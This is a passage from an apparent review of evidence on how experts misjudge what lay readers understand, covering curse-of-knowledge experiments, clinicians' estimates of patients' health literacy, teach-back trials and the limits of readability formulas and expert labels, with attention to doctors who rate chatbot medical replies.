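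The fourth experiment was meant to test this directly, but it is less convincing. Students studied some answers up to three times and others not at all. Some then had to answer each question before estimating for others, while the rest estimated first. Estimating first reduced the students' reliance on their own experience from 0.55 to 0.48, but they did not order the questions more accurately (the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.48 for those who answered first). By the same measure, the appropriate weight for their own experience was only about 0.35, so both groups still relied on it too heavily. Because most of the excess remained, the experiment can't show that removing all of it would be useless.

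The students also had an advantage that experts lack. They had seen the answers minutes before, so they knew why their answering time dropped from about 11 seconds to 4 in the first experiment. Tullis and Feder expect people who have forgotten learning the answers to be more biased. This would explain why fluency seemed to mislead the children but had little or no such effect on the students. A doctor who learned twenty years ago what "an empty stomach" means has no recent memory of learning it as a reminder that other people were never taught it.

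### Smaller effects on a second look

Some well-known effects of the curse of knowledge were smaller when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told students a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another box and rearranges the boxes, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. The students judged how likely Vicki was to look in the red box first. Those who knew the violin was in the red box said 34% on average, and those who knew only that it had been moved said 23%.

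Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of this experiment with a total of about 3,000 people. Their pooled effect was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. The gap was 5 percentage points (22% against 17%) in the largest version, and there was none in the first. With about 50 people in each group, the original study had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect as small as the pooled one. In one version, people who knew the violin was in a different box, or who heard nothing about anyone moving it, also gave the red box higher ratings, so something other than knowledge of where the violin was must have raised them.

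Researchers have had similar trouble with a task in which a listener follows the instructions of someone who can't see all the objects on the shelves between them. Boaz Keysar and colleagues found that listeners often considered objects hidden from the speaker. *The division of labor in communication* (2018) includes a version with 72 people and different objects. These participants made far fewer errors than Keysar's, and no more when they had to allow for the speaker's view than when they didn't. The same research team had found many more errors with Keysar's original objects, so the choice of objects evidently matters a great deal.

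These two tasks are about where a violin is and what somebody can see, which most adults can easily keep track of. Their results don't overturn those of the trivia experiments, where having the answers raised the estimates in all four, but they make it unwise to apply a figure from one task to another. Newton's tappers were off by 47.5 points, Tullis and Feder's students were off by about 10, and some of Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's participants showed no measurable error. A developer who wanted to correct a doctor's ratings by subtracting a standard allowance for expertise could not tell from these results how much to subtract.

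### What helps and what doesn't

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it. Tullis and Feder cite one experiment in which an explicit warning failed, and another in which instructions to concentrate on the other person's perspective also failed. In a study of accounting decisions, rewards and penalties made no difference. These failures are to be expected if people lack information about the other person. A doctor who is warned learns that her estimate of what a patient knows is probably too high, but not by how much, or which phrase will confuse the patient.

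Hinds tried two more specific reminders. She asked experts to recall learning to use the phone, and she gave experts a list of difficulties that beginners commonly have. Neither made their predictions more accurate. The list's failure is more surprising because it gave them real information about beginners. Perhaps they accepted that beginners would run into each difficulty but still imagined getting past it quickly.

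Thinking back probably fails because memory changes along with knowledge. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's coming visit to the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates after the visit, their memories had shifted towards what had happened. People also tend to remember past tasks as having taken less time than they did. An expert who tries to recall being a beginner may therefore remember being quicker and better informed than they were.

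Camerer and colleagues gave feedback to some of the informed students by telling them, after each guess, what the outsiders had actually forecast. These students were no less biased overall than those who weren't told, but there were only 13 of them, with eight companies to learn from, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Larrick and Feiler point out that when weather forecasters give a 90% chance of rain, it rains 90% of the time. Forecasters make predictions every day and find out by the next day whether they were right. Camerer and colleagues cited other laboratory work in doubting that long training would help, but nobody in these experiments practised for nearly as long as a forecaster does. A doctor who rates AI replies usually gets no feedback, because nobody tests the patients.

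Traders did better in an experiment by Camerer and colleagues, in which two groups of nine informed students bought and sold an asset that paid out the outsiders' average forecast. After trading, their guesses were about half as biased as those of students who had worked alone. However, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies, and the traders and the students who worked alone came from different universities. The less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids, offers and trades. Traders could also estimate fairly well afterwards how they ranked on accuracy, with correlations between estimated and actual rank of 0.58 and 0.78 in the two groups.

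Larrick and Feiler's review offers little support for giving more weight to raters who feel sure of their predictions, since confidence and accuracy are only weakly related in most studies. In one study, computing experts gave more accurate estimates than students on questions about computing. But when both groups were asked for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure, their ranges contained it less than half the time. The traders, by contrast, ranked themselves after the trading had finished, when they had already learned the right answers and seen one another trade.

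Information about the people in question does seem to improve predictions. Tullis and Feder cite two older studies in which estimators predicted a particular person's knowledge significantly better when they received cues about that person's experience. They add that teachers' judgments of their students also depend on which cues the teachers have. If the doctor learns that the patient with the antibiotic has asked whether coffee with milk counts as food, the doctor can see where the reply will fail better than by trying to imagine being her. Such cues are easier to get when a reply has one reader than when thousands of people will see it.

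### From a trivia question to a long answer

Tullis and Feder's students estimated what others already knew, using trivia questions with one short answer each. A chatbot's reply may run to several hundred words and is supposed to teach the reader something, so a rater has to estimate both what readers already know and how much the reply will add. An error in the first estimate doesn't necessarily carry over to the second. For example, a reader who has never heard of an "empty stomach" rule can still follow it if the next sentence says how many hours to go without food.

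Small errors in predicting what readers will understand can also add up over a long reply. Suppose a reply contains ten instructions, each of which 95% of patients understand. If misunderstandings of different instructions are independent, about 60% of patients will understand all ten. A doctor who thinks 98% understand each instruction will expect about 82% to understand all ten, so an error of 3 points on each instruction becomes an error of about 22 points on the whole reply. In practice, the same patients tend to struggle with several instructions, which would raise both totals and narrow the gap. None of the laboratory tasks measured how such errors combine, because each prediction was about a single song, forecast, answer or short job.

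The audience in the laboratory was also unusually easy to imagine. Tullis and Feder's students were judging other students from the same introductory courses, and the traders were judging people at their own business school. A physician judging for patients has to guess their schooling and first language as well as their medical knowledge. But a rater can see the reply itself, including any abbreviations or unexplained terms, and may spot obstacles that no trivia question would reveal. Only studies with readers of real medical texts can show whether doctors do spot them.

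## Clinic studies: what professionals think patients understand, and teach-back

Doctors and nurses have an advantage over people who rate a chatbot's replies, because they meet the patients they are judging and can hear how they talk, watch their faces and ask what they already know. Since the early 2000s, researchers have checked how accurate these judgments are. They typically ask a professional after an appointment how well the patient can handle health information, then compare the answer with the patient's result on a test or questionnaire.

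Most of these studies concern health literacy in general rather than patients' understanding of a particular explanation. They show whether professionals picture the audience correctly, which is one part of the two-part bias that Amin and colleagues describe. A doctor who knows that a patient reads poorly may still not notice which sentence of a leaflet will confuse the patient.

### Guessing who will struggle

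*The Agreement between Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Assessment of Patients' Health Literacy* (Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) reviewed seven studies, six from the United States and one from Belgium. In six of the seven, professionals often rated patients' health literacy too high. They overestimated the literacy of 22% to 58% of patients and underestimated that of 5% to 29%. These ranges are only a rough guide, because some percentages refer to all the patients in a study and others only to those with low or adequate health literacy.

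Most of the studies gave patients a test. In the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), for example, patients read 66 health-related words aloud, and the score estimates their reading level. The Belgian study instead asked patients how easy or difficult they found various tasks. Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt call all the results patients' self-reports, although the tests measured how well patients performed.

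Five of the studies, listed here by first author, let readers compare how many patients had low health literacy with how many the professionals thought did.

| Study | How researchers measured health literacy | Low, as measured | Low, as professionals judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass | Word-reading test | 41% | 10% |
| Lindau | Word-reading test | 35% | 41% |
| Rogers | Test of functional health literacy | Under 25% | 30% |
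| Zawilinski | Part test, part self-report | 45% | 34% |
| Storms (Belgium) | Self-report | Under 40% | 10% |

The doctors in Bass's study suspected a literacy problem in 10% of patients, while the test found one in 41%, so they must have missed at least three quarters of the people with low literacy. The professionals in Rogers's study came close to the right number of patients with low health literacy, but only because their mistakes about individuals cancelled out. They overestimated the health literacy of more than half of the patients who had low health literacy and underestimated that of a quarter of the others. In a group of 100 patients like those in the study, about 25 would have low health literacy. The professionals would recognise about 12 of them and wrongly suspect about 19 other people, so most of the people they picked out for extra help wouldn't need it.

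The percentage of correct judgments can also be misleading, because guessing produces some agreement too. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two sets of judgments match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. In a study by Kelly and Haidet, physicians correctly placed 61% of patients in one of four reading categories. Kappa was 0.19, which implies that they would have been right about 52% of the time by chance. The Belgian doctors agreed with about 60% of their patients, but their kappa was 0.03, so they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The highest kappa in the review is 0.43, from Lindau's study.

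The general practitioners in the Belgian study did little better than chance overall, even though some had known their patients for more than ten years. Doctors were less likely to underestimate patients they had known for a long time. The laboratory experiments suggested that information about a person improves predictions of what that person knows, but a doctor may learn a lot about a patient without learning how well the patient reads.

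When someone rates a chatbot's reply for a general audience, the gaps in the table matter more than a low kappa, because the rater does not have to pick out individuals. Those gaps range from about 5 to about 30 points.

Allen, Ghoora and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals’ Estimations of Health Literacy and Numeracy of Patients*, tested literacy and numeracy separately at a London clinic for weight-loss surgery. For the literacy test, 31 patients picked out the real medical terms from a list that included invented ones. The numeracy test had six questions, including one on reading a thermometer and one on working out carbohydrates from a food label. Surgeons, nurses and dietitians looked at both tests, saw their patients as usual, and then estimated the patients' results.

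The professionals put patients in the right literacy category (low, marginal or functional) in 22 of 36 estimates, or 61%. Of the 14 mistakes, 10 were too low. About 81% of the patients had functional literacy, so answering "functional" every time would have been right more often. For numeracy, the professionals named the correct score from 0 to 6 in 5 of 36 estimates, or 14%, which is no better than picking a score at random. Of the 36 numeracy estimates, 23 were too high. Seven patients scored zero, and only six could answer the food-label question.

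The same professionals thus tended to underestimate patients' vocabulary and overestimate their arithmetic. Lowering all their estimates to correct for expert overestimation would have made the literacy estimates worse. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 36 estimates (the 61% could plausibly have been anything from about 45% to 75%), but a rater with the same tendencies could easily approve a reply that uses plain words and difficult arithmetic.

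### The patient's word as a yardstick

Whether a doctor overestimates or underestimates patients' understanding can depend on how that understanding is measured. Dellson, Carlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Patients' and physicians' disagreement on patients' understanding of clinical cancer trial information*, cite a survey of people taking part in cancer trials. In that survey, 72% said they basically understood the study, but only 35% had adequate knowledge on a seven-item test. A doctor who guessed that 55% understood would have been 17 points too low by the patients' own account and 20 points too high by the test.

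This problem affects the study that seems to contradict the rest. In *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy* (2021), Stock, Altin and colleagues had 346 patients in Germany answer a 16-item questionnaire on how easy they find tasks such as understanding and judging health information. The patients' 14 family doctors answered a reworded version on their behalf. The doctor's and patient's answers put the patient in the same category (inadequate, problematic or adequate) in 38% of cases, while random guessing among the three categories would give 33%. The doctor's rating was lower than the patient's in 39% of cases and higher in 23%.

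Stock and colleagues did not test the patients, so they could not tell whether the doctors rated the patients too low or the patients rated themselves too high. For patients aged 60 or under, the average ratings differed by only 0.2 points out of 16, but for older patients the doctors' ratings were 2.8 points lower than the patients' own. The doctors' ratings were also 2.1 points lower for patients with more than one chronic disease, while there was no gap for the others. The doctors may have stereotyped old and ill people, or they may have seen difficulties that these patients did not admit to.

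Relying on self-reports can't fully explain the low ratings. The Belgian doctors rated patients higher than the patients rated themselves on a version of the same questionnaire. Staff at a German orthopaedic clinic mostly did the same in *Patients’ Health Literacy in Rehabilitation* (Voigt-Barbarowicz, Dietz and colleagues, 2022). On a five-point scale for understanding health information, patients rated themselves at most 3.84 on average. Social workers gave them 4.01, physicians 4.04, physiotherapists 4.30 and nurses 4.37, though the researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

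Stock and colleagues suggest that their doctors were less optimistic because they answered a detailed questionnaire instead of a single question. But the orthopaedic staff answered 19 detailed items and still gave high ratings. Age seems a more likely explanation. The orthopaedic study included nobody over 67, while about half of Stock and colleagues' patients were over 60. Those older patients accounted for almost all the disagreement in Stock and colleagues' study.

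Dellson and colleagues collected a doctor's opinion, a patient's opinion and a test result for the same people. They studied 46 patients in Sweden who had just been told about a cancer trial they could join, and the 17 physicians who had told them. Patient and physician each responded to seven statements, such as that the patient had understood all the words in the written information. Depending on the statement, 65% to 91% of patients fully agreed, compared with 42% to 72% of physicians. Patient and physician gave matching answers in 47% to 61% of pairs, and when they differed, the patient was usually more confident.

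The patients also took a 12-question test on how clinical trials work. Neither their own ratings nor the physicians' correlated with their scores. The median score was 11, which left little variation to predict and weakens this evidence. Half the patients had been to college or university, and the test covered trials in general, not the one on offer.

The statement that the patient had understood the purpose of the study allows a fairer comparison, because three of the test questions covered that subject. In 27 of the 46 pairs, the patient's response to the statement matched whether the patient had answered all three questions correctly. The physician's response matched in 22. Patients who were wrong mostly overestimated their own understanding, while physicians who were wrong overestimated and underestimated it about equally often.

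An earlier study by Joffe and colleagues, which Dellson and colleagues describe, also compared both opinions with a test of what patients knew about their trial. Patients' and physicians' opinions each had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the test results. Together, the two studies give little reason to prefer either opinion to a test.

### Why patients say yes

Kreps (2018), in *Promoting patient comprehension of relevant health information*, gives two reasons why patients claim to understand more than they do. Some wrongly believe they have understood, while others know they are confused but say they understand to avoid embarrassment or to look competent. Kreps was criticising a study that asked emergency patients how well they understood their care plans without checking whether they were right.

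Clinicians receive misleading signals of this kind all day. In *Does that make sense?*, a May 2026 lecture, Coleman (2026), a professor of family medicine, lists four: patients nod or say "mm-hmm" while the doctor talks, stay silent when invited to ask questions, say yes when asked whether everything makes sense, and later report in a survey that the staff were easy to understand. In surveys of American patients and of parents of children in hospital, 92% to 97% chose "always" or "usually" on such questions.

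Coleman also describes a study of 50 whiteboards on which hospital staff write information for patients. Every whiteboard contained at least one unexplained piece of jargon, and more than half of the patients had trouble with at least one such term. Coleman's list of terms that patients often misunderstand includes some that look too ordinary to need explaining, such as "fasting", "negative" and "positive". A patient who took "your test was negative" for bad news might still nod, giving the clinician no reason to suspect a problem.

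In the survey of cancer-trial participants, 72 of every 100 people said they understood, but 35 had adequate knowledge. So at least 37 of the 72 who said they understood, just over half, did not have adequate knowledge. That figure comes from one survey and depends on where its researchers set the threshold for "adequate", so it should not be applied to other patients or texts.

### Teach-back, step by step

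Many clinicians are taught to use teach-back instead of asking patients whether they understand. The patient repeats the information in their own words, and the clinician explains again whatever the patient missed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends using teach-back with every patient because clinicians can't reliably tell who needs it.

The clinician starts by taking responsibility for any confusion. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* calls this a "framing statement", meant to make the patient feel less tested. The clinician then explains one small piece of information and asks an open question about it, such as what the patient will tell her partner about the visit. If the answer shows a misunderstanding, the clinician explains the point differently and asks again, moving on only when the patient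 has it right. AHRQ warns that patients who repeat the clinician's exact words may not have understood them.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the antibiotic from the earlier example and tells her to take one capsule every six hours on an empty stomach. The nurse adds, "I want to be sure I've explained that properly. How are you going to take these at home?" The patient replies, "One every six hours, on an empty stomach." Since those are the nurse's own words, the nurse asks a more specific question, "Say you finish lunch at one and your next capsule is due. What would you do?" The patient says she would take it straight away, because she never eats much at lunch.

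"Then I didn't explain it well," says the nurse. "Even a small meal interferes with this medicine. You need to wait two hours after eating, or take it an hour before. So what would you do after that lunch?" This time the patient says she would wait until three. Then she mentions that she works nights and sleeps until the afternoon, and asks whether she should set an alarm.

A yes-or-no question would have ended the conversation after the first answer. The nurse also learned that this patient will be asleep when some of her doses are due, which no rater could have worked out from the text.

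### Scoring the answer

To use restatements as a comprehension test, researchers need a record of what the clinician said and a rule for comparing the patient's answer with it. Sheikh, Brezar and colleagues (2018), in *Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department*, had medical students listen while physicians in Ottawa sent 100 patients home. The students wrote down the instructions and then asked the patients about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back. Two physicians scored the answers on a four-level scale:

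| Score | What the patient's answer showed |
|---|---|
| None | No relation to what the physician had said |
| Poor | A misunderstanding that could lead to harm |
| Adequate | A misunderstanding unlikely to lead to harm |
| Excellent | No gaps |

On this scale, the antibiotic patient's plan to take the capsule straight after lunch would probably count as poor, and her answer after the second explanation as excellent. The choice of question matters because a scorer who compared her first answer with the nurse's instruction word for word would have called it excellent.

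Other studies score patients' understanding differently. *Predictors for patients understanding reason for hospitalization* gave a patient with heart failure full credit for "weak heart" or "fluid in the legs", partial credit for "trouble breathing", and none for "not feeling well". Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024), in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, interviewed clinicians as well as patients and gave each of a patient's six answers 0, 0.5 or 1 point, depending on how well it matched the clinician's.

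The share of patients counted as misunderstanding depends heavily on how large a gap researchers require. Sheikh and colleagues found that 33% of patients had little or no understanding of their treatment, but 70% had at least some gap. For the reasons to come back, the figures were 64% and 91%. The lower figures are a better guide to danger, and the higher ones to whether patients took in everything they were told. The study may have underestimated the problem, because the treating physicians recruited the patients and could have passed over those they expected to do badly.

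When clinicians score restatements, they bring back some of the problem teach-back is meant to remove. A doctor who hears "I'll wait till my stomach's empty" may fill in the missing two hours without noticing, because of the same curse of knowledge that affects predictions. A second physician, like the one Sheikh and colleagues used, may do the same. A question with a definite answer, such as the one about lunch, leaves less to the scorer's judgment. Scores can also be too low, since a patient who speaks the language poorly may know exactly what to do but be unable to explain it. AHRQ advises letting patients look at their handouts as they answer, because the aim is to check understanding, not memory.

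A chatbot could also ask patients to restate what they were told, and *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* (2026) discusses using AI this way. If a model also scored the answers, someone would have to check its scores against scores from people who know what a safe answer is.

### Measuring understanding or improving it

The antibiotic patient's answer about lunch showed that the original instruction had failed. Her later answer, that she would wait until three, showed that the nurse's second explanation had worked. To find out whether its leaflet is clear, a hospital has to record what patients say before anyone corrects them. If it records only their final answers, almost any leaflet will look good, because the nurse will already have corrected the misunderstandings it left.

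Asking patients to restate what they were told may change what they remember, even if nobody corrects them. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), people may retain information better when they have put it into words than when they have only heard it. So if a researcher asks patients for a restatement at the clinic and tests them a week later, the test no longer measures the effect of the leaflet alone. Reviewers tend to separate teach-back used to educate patients from teach-back used to measure their understanding. For instance, *Use and Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method in Patient Education* (2019) covers teach-back as a way of educating patients and excludes studies that used it only to measure understanding.

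A 2003 study of diabetes patients by Schillinger and colleagues first drew attention to teach-back as a way of improving understanding. Patients whose physicians checked their understanding had better control of their blood sugar. But the physicians decided whether to check, and those who did may have been better at other parts of the job.

*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups of patients at an emergency department in Delft, in the Netherlands. The first 239 had only the usual talk with a doctor. The next 244 also had a teach-back conversation with a nurse, which took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds. A researcher then asked all the patients about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and reasons to return, and asked the same questions by phone two to four days later.

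| Patients with a gap in at least one area | Usual discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| On leaving | 49% | 12% |
| After two to four days | 53% | 34% |

The difference shrank from 37 points to 19 within days. Part of the initial advantage probably came from practice, since the patients had just gone over the same four subjects with the nurse. They had also heard some of the information twice, and repeating the instructions alone might have produced some of the same improvement. Mahajan and colleagues did not assign patients to the groups at random, and the researcher who scored the answers knew which group each patient was in. The benefit also looks smaller as an average score, which on leaving rose only from 3.72 to 3.95 on the study's scale from 1 to 4, because most patients in both groups got most things right.

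Earlier emergency-department studies that Mahajan and colleagues summarise also had favourable results, but not on every measure. A 2015 study that included only patients with limited health literacy found better understanding of care after the visit but no significant difference in other areas. A 2017 study tested patients 6 to 30 hours after they left and found the largest gain in knowledge of the diagnosis, but no significant gain in knowledge of medication.

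Reviews have become more cautious as the number of randomised trials has grown. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, reported positive results in 95% of the studies they reviewed, but most of the studies that measured learning did so immediately after teach-back. Vick and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of trials with adults found no consistent effect on knowledge. It found improvements in patients' confidence and in how well they followed health advice, but the evidence for these had low or very low certainty.

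Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, describe that meta-analysis and review nine randomised trials that they chose, with 1,299 participants. The best results were for dosing children's liquid medicine. In a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, 48% of caregivers given standard advice mismeasured a daily medicine by more than a fifth, compared with 5% in the teach-back group. But the teach-back group also received picture-based instructions, a demonstration and a standard measuring device, so it is unclear how much of the difference teach-back caused.

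One of the nine trials isolated the effect of teach-back. Chen and colleagues showed 85 caregivers pictures of the right amount of toothpaste for a small child, and asked about half of them to do a teach-back as well. Those caregivers came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A picture of a smear of toothpaste may be hard to misunderstand, so the trial does not rule out that teach-back helps with harder instructions.

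Some evidence also suggests that teach-back can increase patients' confidence without increasing their knowledge. In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, a small study of people leaving hospital after a stroke, patients who had done a teach-back rated their understanding of their medicines higher a week later than other patients rated theirs. But they knew no more about changes to their medication and were no more likely to take it as prescribed, so a hospital that judged the programme by asking patients whether they understood would have overestimated its benefit.

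### Knowing the dose and measuring it

AHRQ notes that many patients who can correctly say when and how much medicine to take still make mistakes when asked to show how they would take it. It therefore recommends adding a "show-me" step, in which the patient counts out the pills or uses the inhaler in front of the clinician.

A trial by Carroll and colleagues, another of the nine that Şenol and colleagues review, measured both kinds of performance. It followed caregivers who took a child home from hospital with a new liquid medicine.

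| About two days after discharge | Standard advice | With teach-back and demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the dose correctly | 80% | 93% |
| Made an error in measuring it | 54% | 30% |

In both groups, the two percentages add up to well over 100, so many caregivers must have known the dose but still measured it inexactly. But most of these errors were small. The average was 3.3% of the dose after standard advice and 1.0% after the fuller instruction, which would rarely matter to a child's health. For this task, a caregiver who could state the dose was reasonably likely to give roughly the right amount.

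Restatement predicts outcomes less well when they depend on more than following an instruction. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a study by White and colleagues in which patients who answered teach-back questions correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to return within 30 days. Readmissions fell sharply in some hospital programmes that included teach-back, in one case from 27% to 10%, but those programmes also changed their discharge planning and follow-up. A patient with heart failure can understand and follow every instruction and still need to come back, so readmission rates are a poor measure of whether an explanation was clear.

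## Readability formulas and expert labels checked against readers

Teach-back takes a clinician, a patient and a few minutes for each explanation. When that isn't practical, writers often use a readability formula, which a computer can apply to any text in a moment. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) reports that the US Navy was adding or revising about 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year in the 1970s, far too many to test on sailors. It also cites a finding that two thirds of the US states with clear-writing rules for consumer documents had made a formula score the standard.

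AI researchers also rely on readability formulas. *Evaluating the Evaluators* reviewed 18 papers on generating plain-language summaries, short accounts of technical texts for readers without training in the field. The papers used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level more than any other measure, and only four used a language model to judge readability.

Another shortcut is the expert label, where a teacher or editor marks a text as suitable for a group such as beginners. Like a doctor's rating, formula scores and expert labels are predictions about readers. Researchers have checked them against comprehension tests, readers' complaints, eye movements and other people's ratings.

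### What the formula counts

The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The score is meant to be a US school grade, so a text that scores 8 should suit readers at eighth-grade level, about age 13. Raising the average sentence length by one word adds 0.39 to the score, and one extra syllable in every ten words adds 1.18.

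The sentence "The fund has a long put" has six words of one syllable each, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = −1.45, which is below first grade. Yet it means nothing to most lay readers. In finance, a put is the right to sell something at an agreed price, and being long means having bought it. A writer could explain the sentence as "The fund has paid for the right to sell some shares at a fixed price, whatever happens to the market." That version has 20 words and 24 syllables, which gives a grade of 6.4. The formula therefore rates the explanation almost eight grades harder than the jargon it explains, when most lay readers would find it easier.

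Nothing in the formula depends on meaning, or even on grammar. "Put long a has fund the" also scores −1.45.

### Where the weights came from

The weights come from tests in 1974 of 531 US Navy personnel, mostly new recruits not long out of high school. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) report the tests in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. Each person read nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals, on subjects such as saluting, laundry, rope and fog, and took a standard reading test that scored reading ability as a school grade.

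The researchers measured how well people understood the passages with a cloze test, in which readers fill in deleted words. The researchers deleted every fifth word and accepted only the exact word, allowing for minor misspellings. The longer antibiotic reply from the earlier example would become: "Take one capsule four ___ a day, about six ___ apart, at least an ___ before you eat or ___ hours after."

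A cloze test is easy to prepare, and nobody has to decide which questions to ask. But it partly measures how well a reader can guess words from context. Most English speakers could supply "times", "hours" and "hour" in the antibiotic reply without knowing anything about the medicine. They would score 75% even if they didn't know to wait two hours after a meal.

Kincaid and colleagues set the pass mark at a cloze score of 35%, because earlier research had found scores of 35% to 40% comparable to 75% on a multiple-choice test. They then assigned each passage the grade at which half the readers passed, so half of the readers at eighth-grade level failed a grade 8 passage. Even if the formula were perfectly accurate, a hospital that wrote a leaflet at its patients' average reading grade should expect many of them to score below the pass mark.

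Finally, Kincaid and colleagues used regression to find the weights for sentence length and syllable count that best reproduced the measured grades of the 18 passages. Based on their published figures, the formula's grades have a correlation of about 0.75 with the measured ones. Even on these same passages, the formula missed by an average of 2.1 grades and came within one grade for only five of them, although the researchers wrote that readability formulas are accurate to within one grade.

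| Passage | Measured grade | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| When to salute | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Observing sea waves | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| Washing clothes at sea | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| How rope is made | 16.1 | 11.8 |

The passages on waves and rope have almost the same formula score, but readers found one seven grades harder than the other. The laundry passage scores as easier than the saluting passage, but readers found it much harder. New recruits have probably heard a lot about saluting, which would make that passage easy for them however long its words are. A civilian might well find the saluting passage harder, but its score would be the same.

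### Lower scores without better understanding

A readability formula can predict fairly well which existing texts people will understand and still be a poor guide to improving a text. Careful writers may use short words, but they may also order their points sensibly and give examples. If the order and examples are the main reason readers understand these texts, replacing long words with short ones will improve a text's score but not readers' understanding.

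Duffy and U'Ren tested this in five experiments with Navy recruits. They rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test by the usual rules for readable writing, using more familiar words and simpler sentences. Simplifying the words lowered the average grade level from 11.3 to 9.6, simplifying the sentences lowered it to 7.7, and doing both lowered it to 5.5. They varied the time allowed and used both cloze and multiple-choice tests.

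The rewriting made no practical difference to comprehension, except that weak readers did better with simpler words when they had to answer questions after the passage was taken away. Simplifying the words alone had changed the readability score least. Simplifying both words and sentences cut the score by almost six grades but gave weak readers no significant benefit.

George Klare, a readability researcher, had argued that simpler writing makes little difference to readers who are highly motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time. Duffy and U'Ren therefore chose unfamiliar topics and readers with little motivation. They also cite an experiment that taught readers the hard words instead of removing them. The readers' knowledge of the vocabulary improved by 20%, but they didn't understand the text any better.

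### Teachers' labels and what readers understood

An experienced teacher simplifying a text can consider things a formula ignores, such as whether an idiom needs explaining. Vajjala and Lučić (2019), in *On Understanding the Relation between Expert Annotations of Text Readability*, tested whether teachers' labels predict comprehension. They used 15 *Guardian* articles that English teachers had rewritten at three levels (elementary, intermediate and advanced) for adults learning English. In the advanced version of an article about Amsterdam, the city loses its "reputation for tolerance", while in the elementary version people may no longer think it is a liberal city.

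The participants were 112 non-native English speakers at an American university. Each read six different articles, two at each level. An experienced language teacher wrote six questions for each article, with answers that were the same for all three versions. Readers had to give a fact stated in the text (two literal questions), combine facts from different places (two reorganisation questions), or work out something the text did not state (two inference questions). Some questions were true-or-false and others needed a short written answer. Readers answered the literal questions from memory but could look at the text for the rest. They averaged 77 out of 100 on an English test taken at the end.

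Readers scored 4.26 out of 6 on average. Vajjala and Lučić tried to predict the scores from the article's level, the reader's English and the combination of the two. Together these explained 5.3% of the variation in scores. The reader's English was a weak but significant predictor, and the article's level was not significant. Among readers with below-median English, whom simpler texts might have helped most, the same factors explained only 1.4%, and none was significant.

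A low percentage alone doesn't prove that the labels are useless, because a score based on six questions depends a lot on chance. But Vajjala and Lučić also used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that places readers, texts and questions on a common scale of difficulty, and the three levels came out at almost the same point.

The type of question affected scores more than the label did. Readers averaged 1.47 out of 2 on literal questions, 1.45 on reorganisation and 1.33 on inference. They also did slightly better on true-or-false questions than on short answers, as expected, since guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. One of the paper's analyses reports a much larger gap between factual and inference questions. The averages add up to the total for all six questions, so that gap seems to come mostly from comparing points on two factual questions with points on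 one inference question. The true gap was about seven percentage points. A developer who tested one reply with factual questions and another with inference questions could still mistake a gap of that size for a difference in clarity.

The labels may have failed to predict comprehension for several reasons. The students' English was fairly good, so beginners might have benefited more from the elementary versions. Readers could look back at the text for four of the six questions, and Vajjala and Lučić could not check how carefully the students read or what they already knew. The versions may also have been too similar. In most of the articles, the advanced version's sentences averaged 20 to 24 words and the elementary version's 16 to 20. Computer models can tell the three levels apart, so the labels do reflect real differences in the writing, but those differences had little effect on how well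 these readers understood the articles.

### Experts who listed readers' problems

An expert can also mark the places where they expect readers to have trouble, instead of labelling a whole text. De Jong and Lentz (1996), in *Expert judgements versus reader feedback*, asked 15 technical writers to do this for a public information brochure and compared their lists with feedback from 30 readers in the target audience. The writers predicted only a small proportion of the readers' problems, listed many that no reader had reported, and seldom agreed with one another.

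Elling and Lentz (2003), in the Dutch article *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model*, give the hit rates for this study and two similar ones. The experts predicted no more than 15% of readers' problems. In the two studies by De Jong and Lentz, more than 70% of the predicted problems were named by only one expert each. In the later of those two studies, experts did better when their predictions were pooled by group, with two groups of ten finding 60% to 70% of the most important problems.

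Other researchers have reported hit rates from 63% to 100%, but Elling and Lentz point out that they counted hits differently. Some credited a whole group with any problem that one member found. One counted a hit whenever an expert underlined a passage that gave readers trouble, even if the expert had a different problem in mind. The experts in the high-scoring studies also worked with checklists or other aids, so perhaps a good checklist would have helped the others.

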